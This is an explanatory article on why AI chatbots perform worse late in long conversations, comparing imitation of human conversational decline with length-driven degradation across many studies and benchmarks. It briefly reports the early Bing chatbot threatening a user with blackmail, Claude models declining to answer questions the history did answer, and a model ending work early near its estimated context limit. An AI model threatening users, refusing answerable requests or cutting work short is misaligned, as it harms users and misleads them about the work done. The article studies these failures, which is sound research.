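# Why long AI chats get worse: imitation of human conversation or real degradation

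## Why long chats get worse: two explanations and the terms they need

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often do worse late in a long conversation than at the start. They lose track of what the user asked, give less substantial answers, stop before the work is finished, or write as though they were tired or annoyed. One explanation is that a long conversation holds more text than the model can use well. Another is that the model has learned from human writing how conversations deteriorate, and imitates that pattern.

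Both ideas date back at least to February 2023, when Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a new version of Bing with a chatbot that ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) mentions reports that the chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and declared its love for another. After a week, Microsoft published its own account, *The new Bing & Edge*, which Fortune (2023) dates to 15 February. The post said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. It offered two reasons. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which questions it was answering. The model also sometimes tended to mirror the user's tone, though Microsoft thought this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

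Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Its second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, gave only the first reason, confusion, and told users to clear the context after each session. The limit could not show which reason was right, because clearing the context removes both the extra text and the bad tone.

### What the model works from at each turn

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Shanahan and colleagues describe the mechanism as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. To make a chat, the software only has to interleave the user's messages with the model's continuations. Each user message and each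 model reply is a turn.

The model keeps nothing between turns. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's current guide for Claude developers, describes the service as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation again with every new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". The history is the earlier turns that go back to the model each time. Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores the history on its own servers, so that developers send only what is new, but the model still works from the transcript.

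The history grows quickly. If every message and every reply runs to 300 tokens, the model reads 300 tokens before its first reply and 59,700 before its hundredth. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives its size as one million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models, and 200,000 tokens for older ones. A hundred of these exchanges would fill about 6% of the larger window. So an ordinary chat seldom fills the window, and if its length does harm, it does so well short of the limit. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which it and others call context rot.

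Nothing in this arrangement could get tired. Shanahan and colleagues call the model a "disembodied neural network", and it has no energy store to run down. The numbers that make up the network are the same at turn 200 as at turn 1. If someone copied a history of 200 turns into a fresh session on another machine, the next reply would come from the same distribution.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. The chatbot never had an object in mind, and the transcript only narrowed the possibilities. Newer models complicate the example slightly, because many of them write out private reasoning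 before they reply and could note the object there. On Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, this reasoning stays in the history by default, but it is still text that the model reads again at the next turn.

So whatever makes the hundredth reply worse than the first is in the text or in the software that assembles it. This helps researchers because, as Anthropic notes, the earlier replies in a history need not come from Claude. An experimenter can write a history full of errors or insults, or one of the same length without them, and see how the model responds.

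### Degradation and imitated decline

A long chat can get worse through degradation, where the model cannot do better with the input it has, or through imitated decline, where it could do better with the same input but the chat history makes a worse continuation likely. The main suspected cause of degradation is the length effect, which is the loss of quality that more text causes regardless of its content. The suspected cause of imitated decline is a script, which is a familiar sequence of human behaviour that a model can reproduce, such as growing frustrated or wrapping up a conversation. Both degradation and imitated decline can contribute to the same bad reply.

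The word "could" needs a definition. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early model for writing code, defines a model as capable of a task if a better prompt, a little further training or some similar technique gets it to do the task, provided the technique draws on abilities the model already has rather than adding new ones. The researchers then gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. In one condition the example solutions were correct. In another, each contained a subtle bug of the kind programmers often make, such as counting one step too few.

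Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Length cannot explain this, since both conditions had three examples of about the same size. A lack of ability doesn't seem to explain it either, since the larger models should then have shown a smaller gap.

The researchers themselves suggested another explanation, that the buggy examples might have been so unlike anything in training that Codex could not write good code after them. They thought this unlikely, because the public code that Codex learned from contains plenty of such bugs. Still, most of their evidence that Codex could do better came from prompts with clean examples, not buggy ones. In a stricter test, they kept the buggy examples and added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. The instruction gave no help with the problem itself,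 but it improved the results a little. So at least part of the gap was imitation. The rest could be imitation that one line of instruction was too weak to override, or real confusion.

### Why predicting text could teach a decline

Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text such as books, forum threads, interviews and code. Its training rewards it for matching the text that came next, regardless of quality. If quarrels in that text tend to turn curt, and long meetings tend to end with people excusing themselves, a model that predicts well will produce curt replies and excuses to leave at similar points.

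To predict people's words, a model also has to track what sort of people they are. Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, show this in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) with the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. The researchers use the word persona for a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way.

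Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant with a consistent manner. Marks and colleagues think it mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and that a chatbot's user is talking to something like a character in a story the model writes. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, who both wrote in 2022, and Shanahan's group.

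A character can change as a story goes on. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the developer's description of the assistant is necessarily brief, and that the conversation adds to it and may overwrite it. A user can thus unintentionally lead the model into another role, such as the rejected lover, a stock figure in fiction. Ben Schmidt applied the same idea to Bing within days of Microsoft's post, in *You've never talked to a language model* (2023). He argued that the model in effect predicts both sides of a conversation, and that the software only lets it write one of them. On this account, Bing's conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose got worse because the model was keeping track of it rather well. Once Bing's character had declared its love for Roose, the plausible next step was to keep returning to the subject, since people who confess a secret love do not usually let it drop.

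The two kinds of failure can look identical from the outside. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who states that water boils at 50 °C. The sentence would be the same whether the character's author intended the mistake or believed it.

Some of the evidence that models pick up human slackness or distress is weak. In December 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and a few suggested that it had learned from people to ease off before the holidays. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that one developer got answers 5% shorter when the prompt gave the month as December than when it gave May, but called the hypothesis unproven. Had it held up, it would have shown imitation separately from any effect of long input, because changing the name of a month barely changes the input's length.

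A later example is more relevant to long sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, sometimes wrote expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse at the same moments. Marks and colleagues doubt that post-training would have encouraged reactions that hurt performance, and think it more likely that the model was predicting how a person in that position would respond. That is a reasonable explanation for the panicky language, but the panic didn't necessarily make the reasoning worse, since a difficult stretch of the game could have caused both.

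A serious objection to the whole view is that developers have greatly expanded post-training, and enough of it might give a model habits that no character in its pretraining text had. Marks and colleagues accept this possibility. They add that their account did not seem to them to predict behaviour any less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement. The objection matters for late-session decline in particular. A model might cut its work short because post-training had rewarded brief answers. It could then do better with the same input, even though its decline did not come from imitating people.

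### Other causes, and what depends on the answer

Several other problems can look similar to the user. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes when the history contains their own earlier mistakes, which they call self-conditioning. A model can also misjudge how much context it has left. Anthropic saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrap up work early as it neared what it estimated to be its context limit, a habit largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5. A user may also state a requirement only after the model has settled on an answer that ignores it. Finally, the surrounding software may be at fault. In spring 2026, a bug in the coding tool Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful, as Anthropic describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

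Popular accounts tend to treat the two explanations as one. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* (2026) attributes most of the problem to context rot.

An imitated decline still harms the user. A program with a bug fails whether the model was unable to write a correct one or was continuing in the style of the buggy code above it. But the two causes need different remedies. For degradation, the obvious remedy is less text. Compaction replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary so that the session can continue, while a context reset clears the history and starts again with a short handover note. For an imitated decline, the content has to change, whatever its length. The user can delete a quarrel from the history or add an instruction. A developer can use a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the reply that the model must then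 continue, or can work on the model's persona in post-training.

A context reset with a neutral note should help under either explanation, so its success does little to show which one is correct. Compaction is a better test. Suppose a summary cuts a session to a twentieth of its length but records that three attempts have failed and the user is furious. If length was the problem, the next reply should improve. If the model was imitating a human conversation that was going badly, the reply should improve only a little, because the summary still describes that conversation.

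## How human conversations change as they go on

The imitation explanation assumes that human conversations tend to get worse as they go on, and that models were trained on enough of them to learn this pattern. Since at least the 1960s, linguists, sociologists and psychologists have studied how conversations change as they continue. They have found several patterns, including some in which the conversation improves.

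### Taking turns and fixing trouble

Much of this work belongs to conversation analysis, the close study of recorded everyday talk. Analysts transcribe pauses, overlaps and cut-off words, then look for what speakers regularly do at each point. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) describes how people manage to speak mostly one at a time. Speakers build a turn from units such as a sentence, a clause or a single word, and listeners can usually tell when a unit is about to end. The current speaker may pick the next one, for example by asking them a question. Otherwise somebody starts to talk. Conversation has no preset order or length of turns, unlike a formal debate, and no preset overall length.

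Turn-taking works the same way at every turn. Learning turn-taking alone would not make a model's hundredth reply worse than its tenth, so any human pattern of decline must depend on something else.

Trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding is one candidate for what changes as a conversation goes on. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, use the word repair for the ways people deal with this trouble. Repair includes searching for a forgotten name, so it does not require a mistake. Speakers fix most trouble themselves, usually within the same turn. Listeners tend to wait until the turn is over, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it. When listeners step in, they mostly point to the trouble and let the speaker fix it. The vast majority of repairs are quick and successful.

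If one question doesn't clear up a misunderstanding, the listener's next questions tend to be more specific. "Huh?" is the weakest because it doesn't locate the problem. A question word such as "who?" or "where?" is stronger, and a partial repetition or a guess that begins "You mean" is stronger still. In one recording, a speaker says a cousin teaches "there". The listener asks where, then repeats the answer, "Columbia?", then asks whether the speaker means Manhattan. A chatbot that imitated this pattern would ask more specific questions after each misunderstanding.

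People also give up. In another recording, a speaker asks for an opinion, gets only "Hm?" in reply, and tells the other person to forget it. So people respond to even a short run of failed repair in more than one way, and only some of those responses look like decline.

### Why later turns get shorter

The best-measured change over a conversation is that people use fewer words for things they have already discussed. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied eight pairs of Stanford students, with an opaque screen between the two students in each pair. Both had the same 12 cards of tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time,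 in about 25 minutes total.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. They needed 3.7 speaking turns per figure at first and about one by the end. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this as a process of agreement. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it or asks for more detail. Once both have accepted a description, they can use a shorter version of it next time. Consistent with this account, matchers asked for more detail on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last.

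The students' descriptions probably didn't get shorter because they were bored or tired. They misplaced only 2% of the figures overall, so carelessness is unlikely. A 1964 experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite, provides better evidence. Speakers in that experiment shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could talk back, whereas tired speakers should have shortened them either way.

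Descriptions also got shorter within each round, possibly because the task got easier as fewer figures remained to choose from. They shrank by 4.6 words with each successive figure in the first round but by only 0.4 in the sixth, although the choice narrowed just as fast. By the sixth round, the pairs had settled on names that worked however many figures were left.

Eight pairs is a small sample, but Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) note in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* that other researchers have found the same pattern many times. In their own later study, one pair used 54 words for a figure, then 11, then 4. Speakers also take up words that their partners have used more often, a finding that Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) credit to Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*.

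A late reply of half the usual length isn't necessarily a sign of decline, because the two sides may have agreed earlier on what a short phrase means. Before counting the reply as decline, a researcher has to check whether it still communicates what it needs to. The 2023 test of whether ChatGPT got "lazy" in December compared only the length of its answers, so even a firm result would not have shown whether the answers were worse.

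### A human habit that models did not copy

If models reproduced whatever people regularly do over a conversation, they should shorten their references too. In 2025 they mostly didn't.

Jones and colleagues ran a version of the tangram game in October 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5. Partners took turns as director over 50 rounds, with each of ten figures coming up five times. Pairs of humans shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Pairs of GPT-5 copies barely shortened theirs, from 58 words to 56, but their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%.

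Mixed pairs (one person and GPT-5) did worse than unmixed pairs of either kind. Their accuracy rose from 54% to only about 70% by the end. The human partners often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt, and GPT-5 mostly described shapes, while people preferred comparisons such as a skater or a dancer. A long exchange between a person and a model can therefore go poorly without getting worse over time, because the two never establish much common ground.

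The habit also appears in written text. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) made 11,106 training examples from passages in 2,000 television scripts where characters mention something again in fewer words. They tested several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a word game in which a speaker repeatedly describes everyday objects without naming them. By default, the models did not shorten their descriptions. After post-training on the television examples, which did not include the game, the models that could be retrained shortened their messages by up to 26%, and listeners became more accurate.

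Rewards can produce the same habit in models. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), researchers rewarded models for being understood and for using few words. In games with human listeners, the trained models shortened their messages by 41% for photographs and 29% for tangrams, and listeners picked the right image more often.

These results weaken any argument that a model must do something simply because people do it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people have a reason to be brief that a model lacks, because speaking takes them time and energy. Post-training for full, careful answers might also have suppressed a habit that the base model had. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on. Its messages to human partners then matched the length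 of people's messages, but accuracy was still lower than in human pairs. This shows that GPT-5 could shorten its descriptions when instructed, but not that it tended to do so unprompted.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer assistants may behave differently. A model that fails to copy one human pattern might still copy another, especially one with stronger cues in the text.

### Complaints, arguments and walkouts

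Studies of complaints and arguments are the closest match to an AI chat that turns sour, but they mostly concern a lack of sympathy or persistent bad behaviour, rather than repeated failed attempts to fix a problem in the conversation.

*Why affiliation matters* examines 95 complaint calls to Britain's National Health Service. Affiliation here means showing support for the caller's hurt and their reasons for complaining. When call handlers did this at the right moment, it helped to calm the complaint and move the call along. When they didn't, or did it at the wrong point, the complaint could escalate, and blame was a repeated feature of the escalation. The researchers analysed only two calls in close detail, so the study is better evidence of how escalation works than of how common it is. But it suggests that a long complaint call need not turn angry, since much depends on how the handler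 responds.

*In the heat of the sequence* (Dersley and Wootton, 2001) analysed three arguments that ended with one person walking out. The complaints attributed general personal failings to the other person, and the arguments came to focus on what people were doing at that moment. The person who walked out seemed to be reacting to the criticised behaviour having continued. This resembles a user who keeps complaining about the same error, and researchers have used repeated rejection to provoke frustrated replies from Google's Gemma and Gemini models. Because all three arguments ended in a walkout, they cannot show how often persistent failure leads to one.

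Conversations can escalate without a failure. *Going too far* (Drew and Walker, 2009) shows how a complaint can grow through agreement. One person hints at a grievance, and the other joins in and may be the first to complain openly. Each supports the other more strongly, until the second person goes further than the first wanted. A chatbot that readily agrees with an aggrieved user could follow this pattern while remaining friendly.

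Escalation is not always gradual. In most of the news interview walkouts studied in *Walking out on air* (Llewellyn and Butler, 2010), hostility became visible only when the guest left. A model that imitated such an interview would behave normally for many turns and then change abruptly.

### Tiring work is a separate matter

Mental fatigue is a change in a person after long or demanding effort. Psychologists usually study it with sustained tasks, such as watching a display for rare signals, and people tend to respond more slowly and miss more signals over time. It can happen to someone working in silence, so it is not specific to conversation. The students in the tangram experiment became more efficient over about 25 minutes, but we can't infer much from that about how they would have performed after eight hours.

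A model cannot tire, so it could at most imitate the signs of fatigue in writing, such as careless errors, thin answers or remarks about the late hour. To do that, it would need some cue that its character should be tired. Fatigue in people depends partly on sleep and hours worked, and a plain transcript records neither. A hundred messages might span one busy hour or several weeks of occasional questions. Timestamps, a long list of finished tasks or a user's comment about a hard day would be better cues than the number of turns.

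Late messages in a conversation can be brief because people are tired or because they have agreed on short names for things. Fatigue should also increase errors and slow people down, while shared names let them work faster without losing accuracy.

### A dialogue whose human half got better

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, September 2025) compared human-written and model-written replies over the course of the same dialogue, a training scenario in which a customer negotiates a contract with a software supplier. The scenario's writers had scripted both sides. For 23 of the supplier's turns, the researchers also had a model write an alternative reply. They used a small, eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that they had trained further on 90 similar scenarios.

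Thirty-eight people compared and rated the replies. In a pilot, the researchers found that judging all 23 pairs in one sitting could tire people, so each rater judged only the first 12 turns or the last 11. As a result, different people judged the early and late parts of the dialogue.

Overall quality was rated on a scale from 1 to 5. The analysis gave a coefficient of +0.027 for each turn and an interaction of −0.029 between turn and the source of the reply. If the human-written replies are the baseline, as they are in the paper's second experiment, their ratings rose by 0.027 points per turn and the model's fell by 0.002 (0.027 − 0.029). Between the first and last of the 23 turns, the human-written replies gained about 0.6 points and the model's lost about 0.04.

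Lu and colleagues' coefficients suggest that the model's performance stayed almost flat while the human-written replies improved, although their paper describes the model's performance as degrading sharply. The same holds for naturalness and fit with the context, where the model's slopes are −0.005 and −0.004 on three-point scales. When raters chose directly between the two replies, most preferred the human one in 20 of the 23 turns, but this preference showed no significant trend over the dialogue.

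The human-written replies had several advantages that grew as the negotiation became more concrete. The customer's lines followed the original script, so they responded to offers that the human-written supplier had made. At turn 12, for example, that supplier offered a free consultant for two weeks, and the customer then expressed appreciation for the suggestion. The model's reply at that turn said that the supplier couldn't give discounts, and only 5% of raters preferred it. The prompt included the customer's next line, so the model could have written a reply that fitted it, but the prompt also limited the model to one sentence, while the human-written replies often had two or three. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the history shown to the model contained its own earlier replies or the human ones. If it contained the model's own, self-conditioning may also have contributed to the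 model's low rating.

A second experiment covered three more scenarios of over 30 turns each, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The human-written replies again improved, by 0.019 points per turn. The model's replies again stayed roughly flat, improving by 0.017 points per turn less than the human ones, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067).

The study therefore offers little evidence that the model imitated a human decline. The human replies in the comparison did not decline, and some of the model's training examples probably built towards a good outcome in the same way. Scriptwriters wrote the human replies, following what the training company considered the best path through the negotiation, so people talking live might do worse. But models also learn from scripted dialogue, and much of it is written to build towards an outcome.

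### Which pattern, and what sets it off

Human conversations don't all get worse in the same way, so a model has no single pattern of decline to copy. Anyone who attributes a bad reply late in a chat to imitation has to say which human pattern the model is following and what earlier in the chat triggers it. Otherwise, imitation can explain almost any result: shorter replies could count as tiredness, longer ones as a growing argument, and a sudden refusal as someone walking out.

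These patterns lead to different predictions if they are specified in advance. If a model is imitating someone in an argument, ten rejections in a short session should make its replies worse than a hundred friendly turns would. If it is imitating a tired person, a remark about the late hour should affect its replies even near the start. If it is winding up a conversation, as Claude may be when it tells users to go to sleep, it should respond to signs that the conversation is ending. If its replies are getting shorter because of shared understanding, they should stay accurate, and longer explanations should return when the topic changes.

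None of these patterns depends directly on the number of turns, but a longer session leaves more room for rejections, remarks about the time and signs that the conversation is ending. Decline from imitation would therefore tend to increase with length, as would decline caused by length itself.

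## What length alone does to a model

Researchers measure the effect of length by keeping a question fixed and adding more and more unrelated text. In experiments of this kind in 2025, most of the models tested performed worse as the text grew, sometimes after only a few thousand tokens. These experiments are the best evidence for degradation because the added text usually contains no declining conversation for the model to imitate.

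### Why a long input can be harder to use

Nearly all chatbots run on transformers, neural networks built around a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, the network scores every earlier token for relevance. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. If sᵢ is the score of token i, that token's weight is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all n tokens.

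The weights add up to 1, so each added token takes some weight from the others. If a useful token gets 1,000 times the weight of each of n useless tokens, its share of the total is 1,000 / (1,000 + n). That share is 50% with 1,000 useless tokens and about 1% with 100,000. To get back to 50%, the useful token's score would have to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6. A model can learn to make the differences between scores larger, and it runs many of these calculations in parallel, so dilution makes failure more likely but not certain. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) observed dilution in an experiment with neutral filler. Attention to the start of the prompt was substantial with a context of 192 tokens but close to zero with 1,446.

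Similar passages make this worse. A passage that resembles the right one can score almost as high, while text on an unrelated subject should score low. A long chat about a single project is full of similar passages, such as three drafts of the same budget.

Models also get less training on long inputs. A text of L tokens contains L − d pairs of tokens that are d apart, so a 10,000-token text has 9,999 pairs of neighbours but only 1,000 pairs that are 9,000 apart. Texts of 9,000 tokens or fewer have no pairs that far apart. A model therefore has far more examples for learning to connect nearby tokens than for learning to connect distant ones.

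### Finding one sentence in a long text

In an influential early paper, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information less well when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end.

*Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It mostly used a task called needle in a haystack, in which the researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They kept the sentence and question the same while changing the amount of surrounding text. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the hidden sentence was worded less like the question. Unlike Liu's group, they found no notable difference in accuracy between the 11 positions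 where they placed the sentence.

The next test added sentences similar to the one containing the answer. One question asked for the best writing advice the user had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. An added sentence said that a college professor had advised writing every day. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer.

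Models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays into random order than when it left the essays intact. Both versions had the same sentences and the same length, so even fairly neutral text can do more or less harm depending on its order.

The test closest to an ordinary chat used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Models answered with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering helped in both conditions but did not close the gap.

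The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Some of these refusals may have been overcautious, and a firmer instruction to look again might have reduced them.

Chroma also had models copy out one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in the sequence. Accuracy again fell with length, but the output grew along with the input. Any early mistake became part of the text the model was continuing, so the result mixes the effect of length with self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues separate the two effects in a running-sum test by correcting the earlier answers in the history.

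When asked to copy 5,000 words that were almost all "golden", Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. The prompt contained no conversation, though the reply sounds like human tiredness. On similar prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of hyphens and what looked like part of a web address about Orange County. The long repetition probably caused both models to stop copying and continue with whatever text was plausible at that point. Still, people do complain about pointless chores, so imitation of such complaints may have shaped what Qwen wrote.

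### When the model can find everything it needs

In all these tests, a model may fail simply because it doesn't find the right passage. Du, Tian and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They took short problems that models usually solve, put each problem's information at the start of the input and its question at the end, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens between them. Separately, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word.

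The main experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With essays as padding, Llama could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them had dropped by 24.2%. This shows that Llama could find the information, but the recitation was a separate request, so Llama may not always have found it while solving the problems.

Blank spaces also lowered accuracy. In one example, Du and colleagues gave a model the values x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a question about x3. The model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it could not find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2. Without the spaces, it answered 146. Even when the information was moved to the end, right beside the question, putting 30,000 spaces before both lowered accuracy by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for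 Mistral.

The strictest version of the experiment blocked all attention to the padding. The model then used the same tokens as in the short problem, and only the distance between the information and the question changed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without padding and with 30,000 blocked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list of 50 | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
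| School maths problems | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Short programming problems | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

The remaining explanation for these losses is the distance itself. The padding received no attention, so neither dilution nor competition from similar passages can explain them. Du and colleagues connect the result to earlier work on position biases that models acquire in training.

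Larger models from the same period were much less affected. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every addition problem. On the school maths problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. The severe losses in the table should therefore not be read as typical of commercial chatbots, even those from 2024.

Spaces and blocked tokens contain no social cues, such as annoyance, goodbyes or mentions of the late hour, so these experiments measure only the effect of length. A history of the same length in which a user rejects every answer might do more harm, but these experiments can't measure how much more. They also scored answers as right or wrong, so they help to explain why a model loses track but not why it starts to sound irritated.

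As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essay padding, this raised Mistral's score on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model had the ability but could not use it reliably with so much text in front of it. In a real chat, this remedy would work much like a context reset, which should help whether the cause is imitation or real degradation. Other researchers have tested trimmed context in web-coding chats.

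### How far newer models have improved

The most useful test for comparing recent models is the eight-needle version of MRCR v2. A model receives a long conversation containing several very similar requests and must return the reply to a specified one, so the test combines length with competing passages. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro with one million tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and one million tokens.

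By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 96.3% in that range, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On inputs half as long, the scores were 100% and 91.5%. The software developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's long-standing problems, which seems fair for finding the right passage. But Du and colleagues showed that a model can find a passage and still reason badly with it, so a near-perfect MRCR score doesn't rule out a length effect on harder tasks.

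Tests that require more reasoning still show a decline. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of connections between points, and in one version the model has to trace paths outward from a starting point. On this version, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with one million, according to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's own results. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Length is not the only cause, because a longer list also means a larger network to search, as Chroma points out. On an easier version that asks only which points lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with one million tokens. It could evidently read an input that long but had more trouble carrying out many steps on it.

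### Keeping facts over many turns

Padding usually comes in one block, but a chat grows turn by turn. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave two models 12 facts, such as a project's codename, at the start of a conversation. Each user message then contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the researchers stopped at turn 142, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right at turn 200. When a user message gave a different codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original and asked for clarification.

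The test was easier than it sounds. The models regularly summarised the session and often restated the facts, so a recent copy was usually close by. The distracting text was also mostly unrelated, and the models only had to repeat the facts. Still, the result counts against the idea that models inevitably forget what they were told at the start of a long chat. It is compatible with Du's finding, because models can recall facts at lengths where their reasoning suffers.

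Another of Ma and Liu's experiments shows why a short answer late in a chat should be compared with an early one. When they asked for a 1,000-word essay in a fresh session, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and DeepSeek wrote 130. When they added an instruction to be exhaustive and made the choice of words slightly more random, the models wrote 988 and 712 words. Both models could have written more the first time, and the short essays weren't caused by a long chat history.

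A harder test with real conversations gave less encouraging results. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 100 spoken sessions, some as long as 60 turns or about half an hour. At each turn, the model had to decide whether the user needed help, and either offer it or stay silent. The score averages accuracy on turns where help was needed and accuracy on turns where it wasn't, so a model that always stayed silent would get 50%.

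GPT-5-Mini's overall score fell from 86.7% in the first four turns to 70.3% in turns 57 to 60. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 85.6% to 89.2% by turns 9 to 12, then fell to 70.8%. The figures from Xie and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that smaller models degrade more clearly, while stronger ones may benefit from a warm-up period. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did get much worse at noticing when help was needed, falling from 30.3% to 7.8%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 2.4 points on the overall score, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 2.8. Those two started near 63%, so their scores had less room to fall than those of the leading models.

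Size doesn't seem to be the deciding factor either. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 63.4% to 53.6%, while IntentFlow, the researchers' further-trained version of it with a memory system, fell from 86.1% to 81.8%.

Length alone is also unlikely to explain all of this, since half an hour of speech at 150 words a minute is only about 6,000 tokens. The two leading models also got worse in different ways. GPT-5-Mini increasingly stayed silent when the user needed help, while Gemini 3 Flash increasingly interrupted when the user didn't need it. Later parts of a real conversation may be harder to judge. The sessions averaged 39 turns, so the final scores also come only from the longer ones.

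### The Fatigue Index

Two papers from 2026 try to measure degradation inside the model while it writes. Both call it "cognitive fatigue", a term that Marwah and colleagues describe as a deliberate analogy, with no claim that the model experiences anything. What they measure is drift in three signals:

- **Attention to the prompt** is the share of attention that the network's last layer gives to the opening of the prompt, up to 64 tokens.
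- **Embedding drift** is the distance between the network's current internal state, represented as a list of numbers, and its state at the end of the prompt.
- **Next-token entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means it strongly favours a few, as it does when repeating itself.

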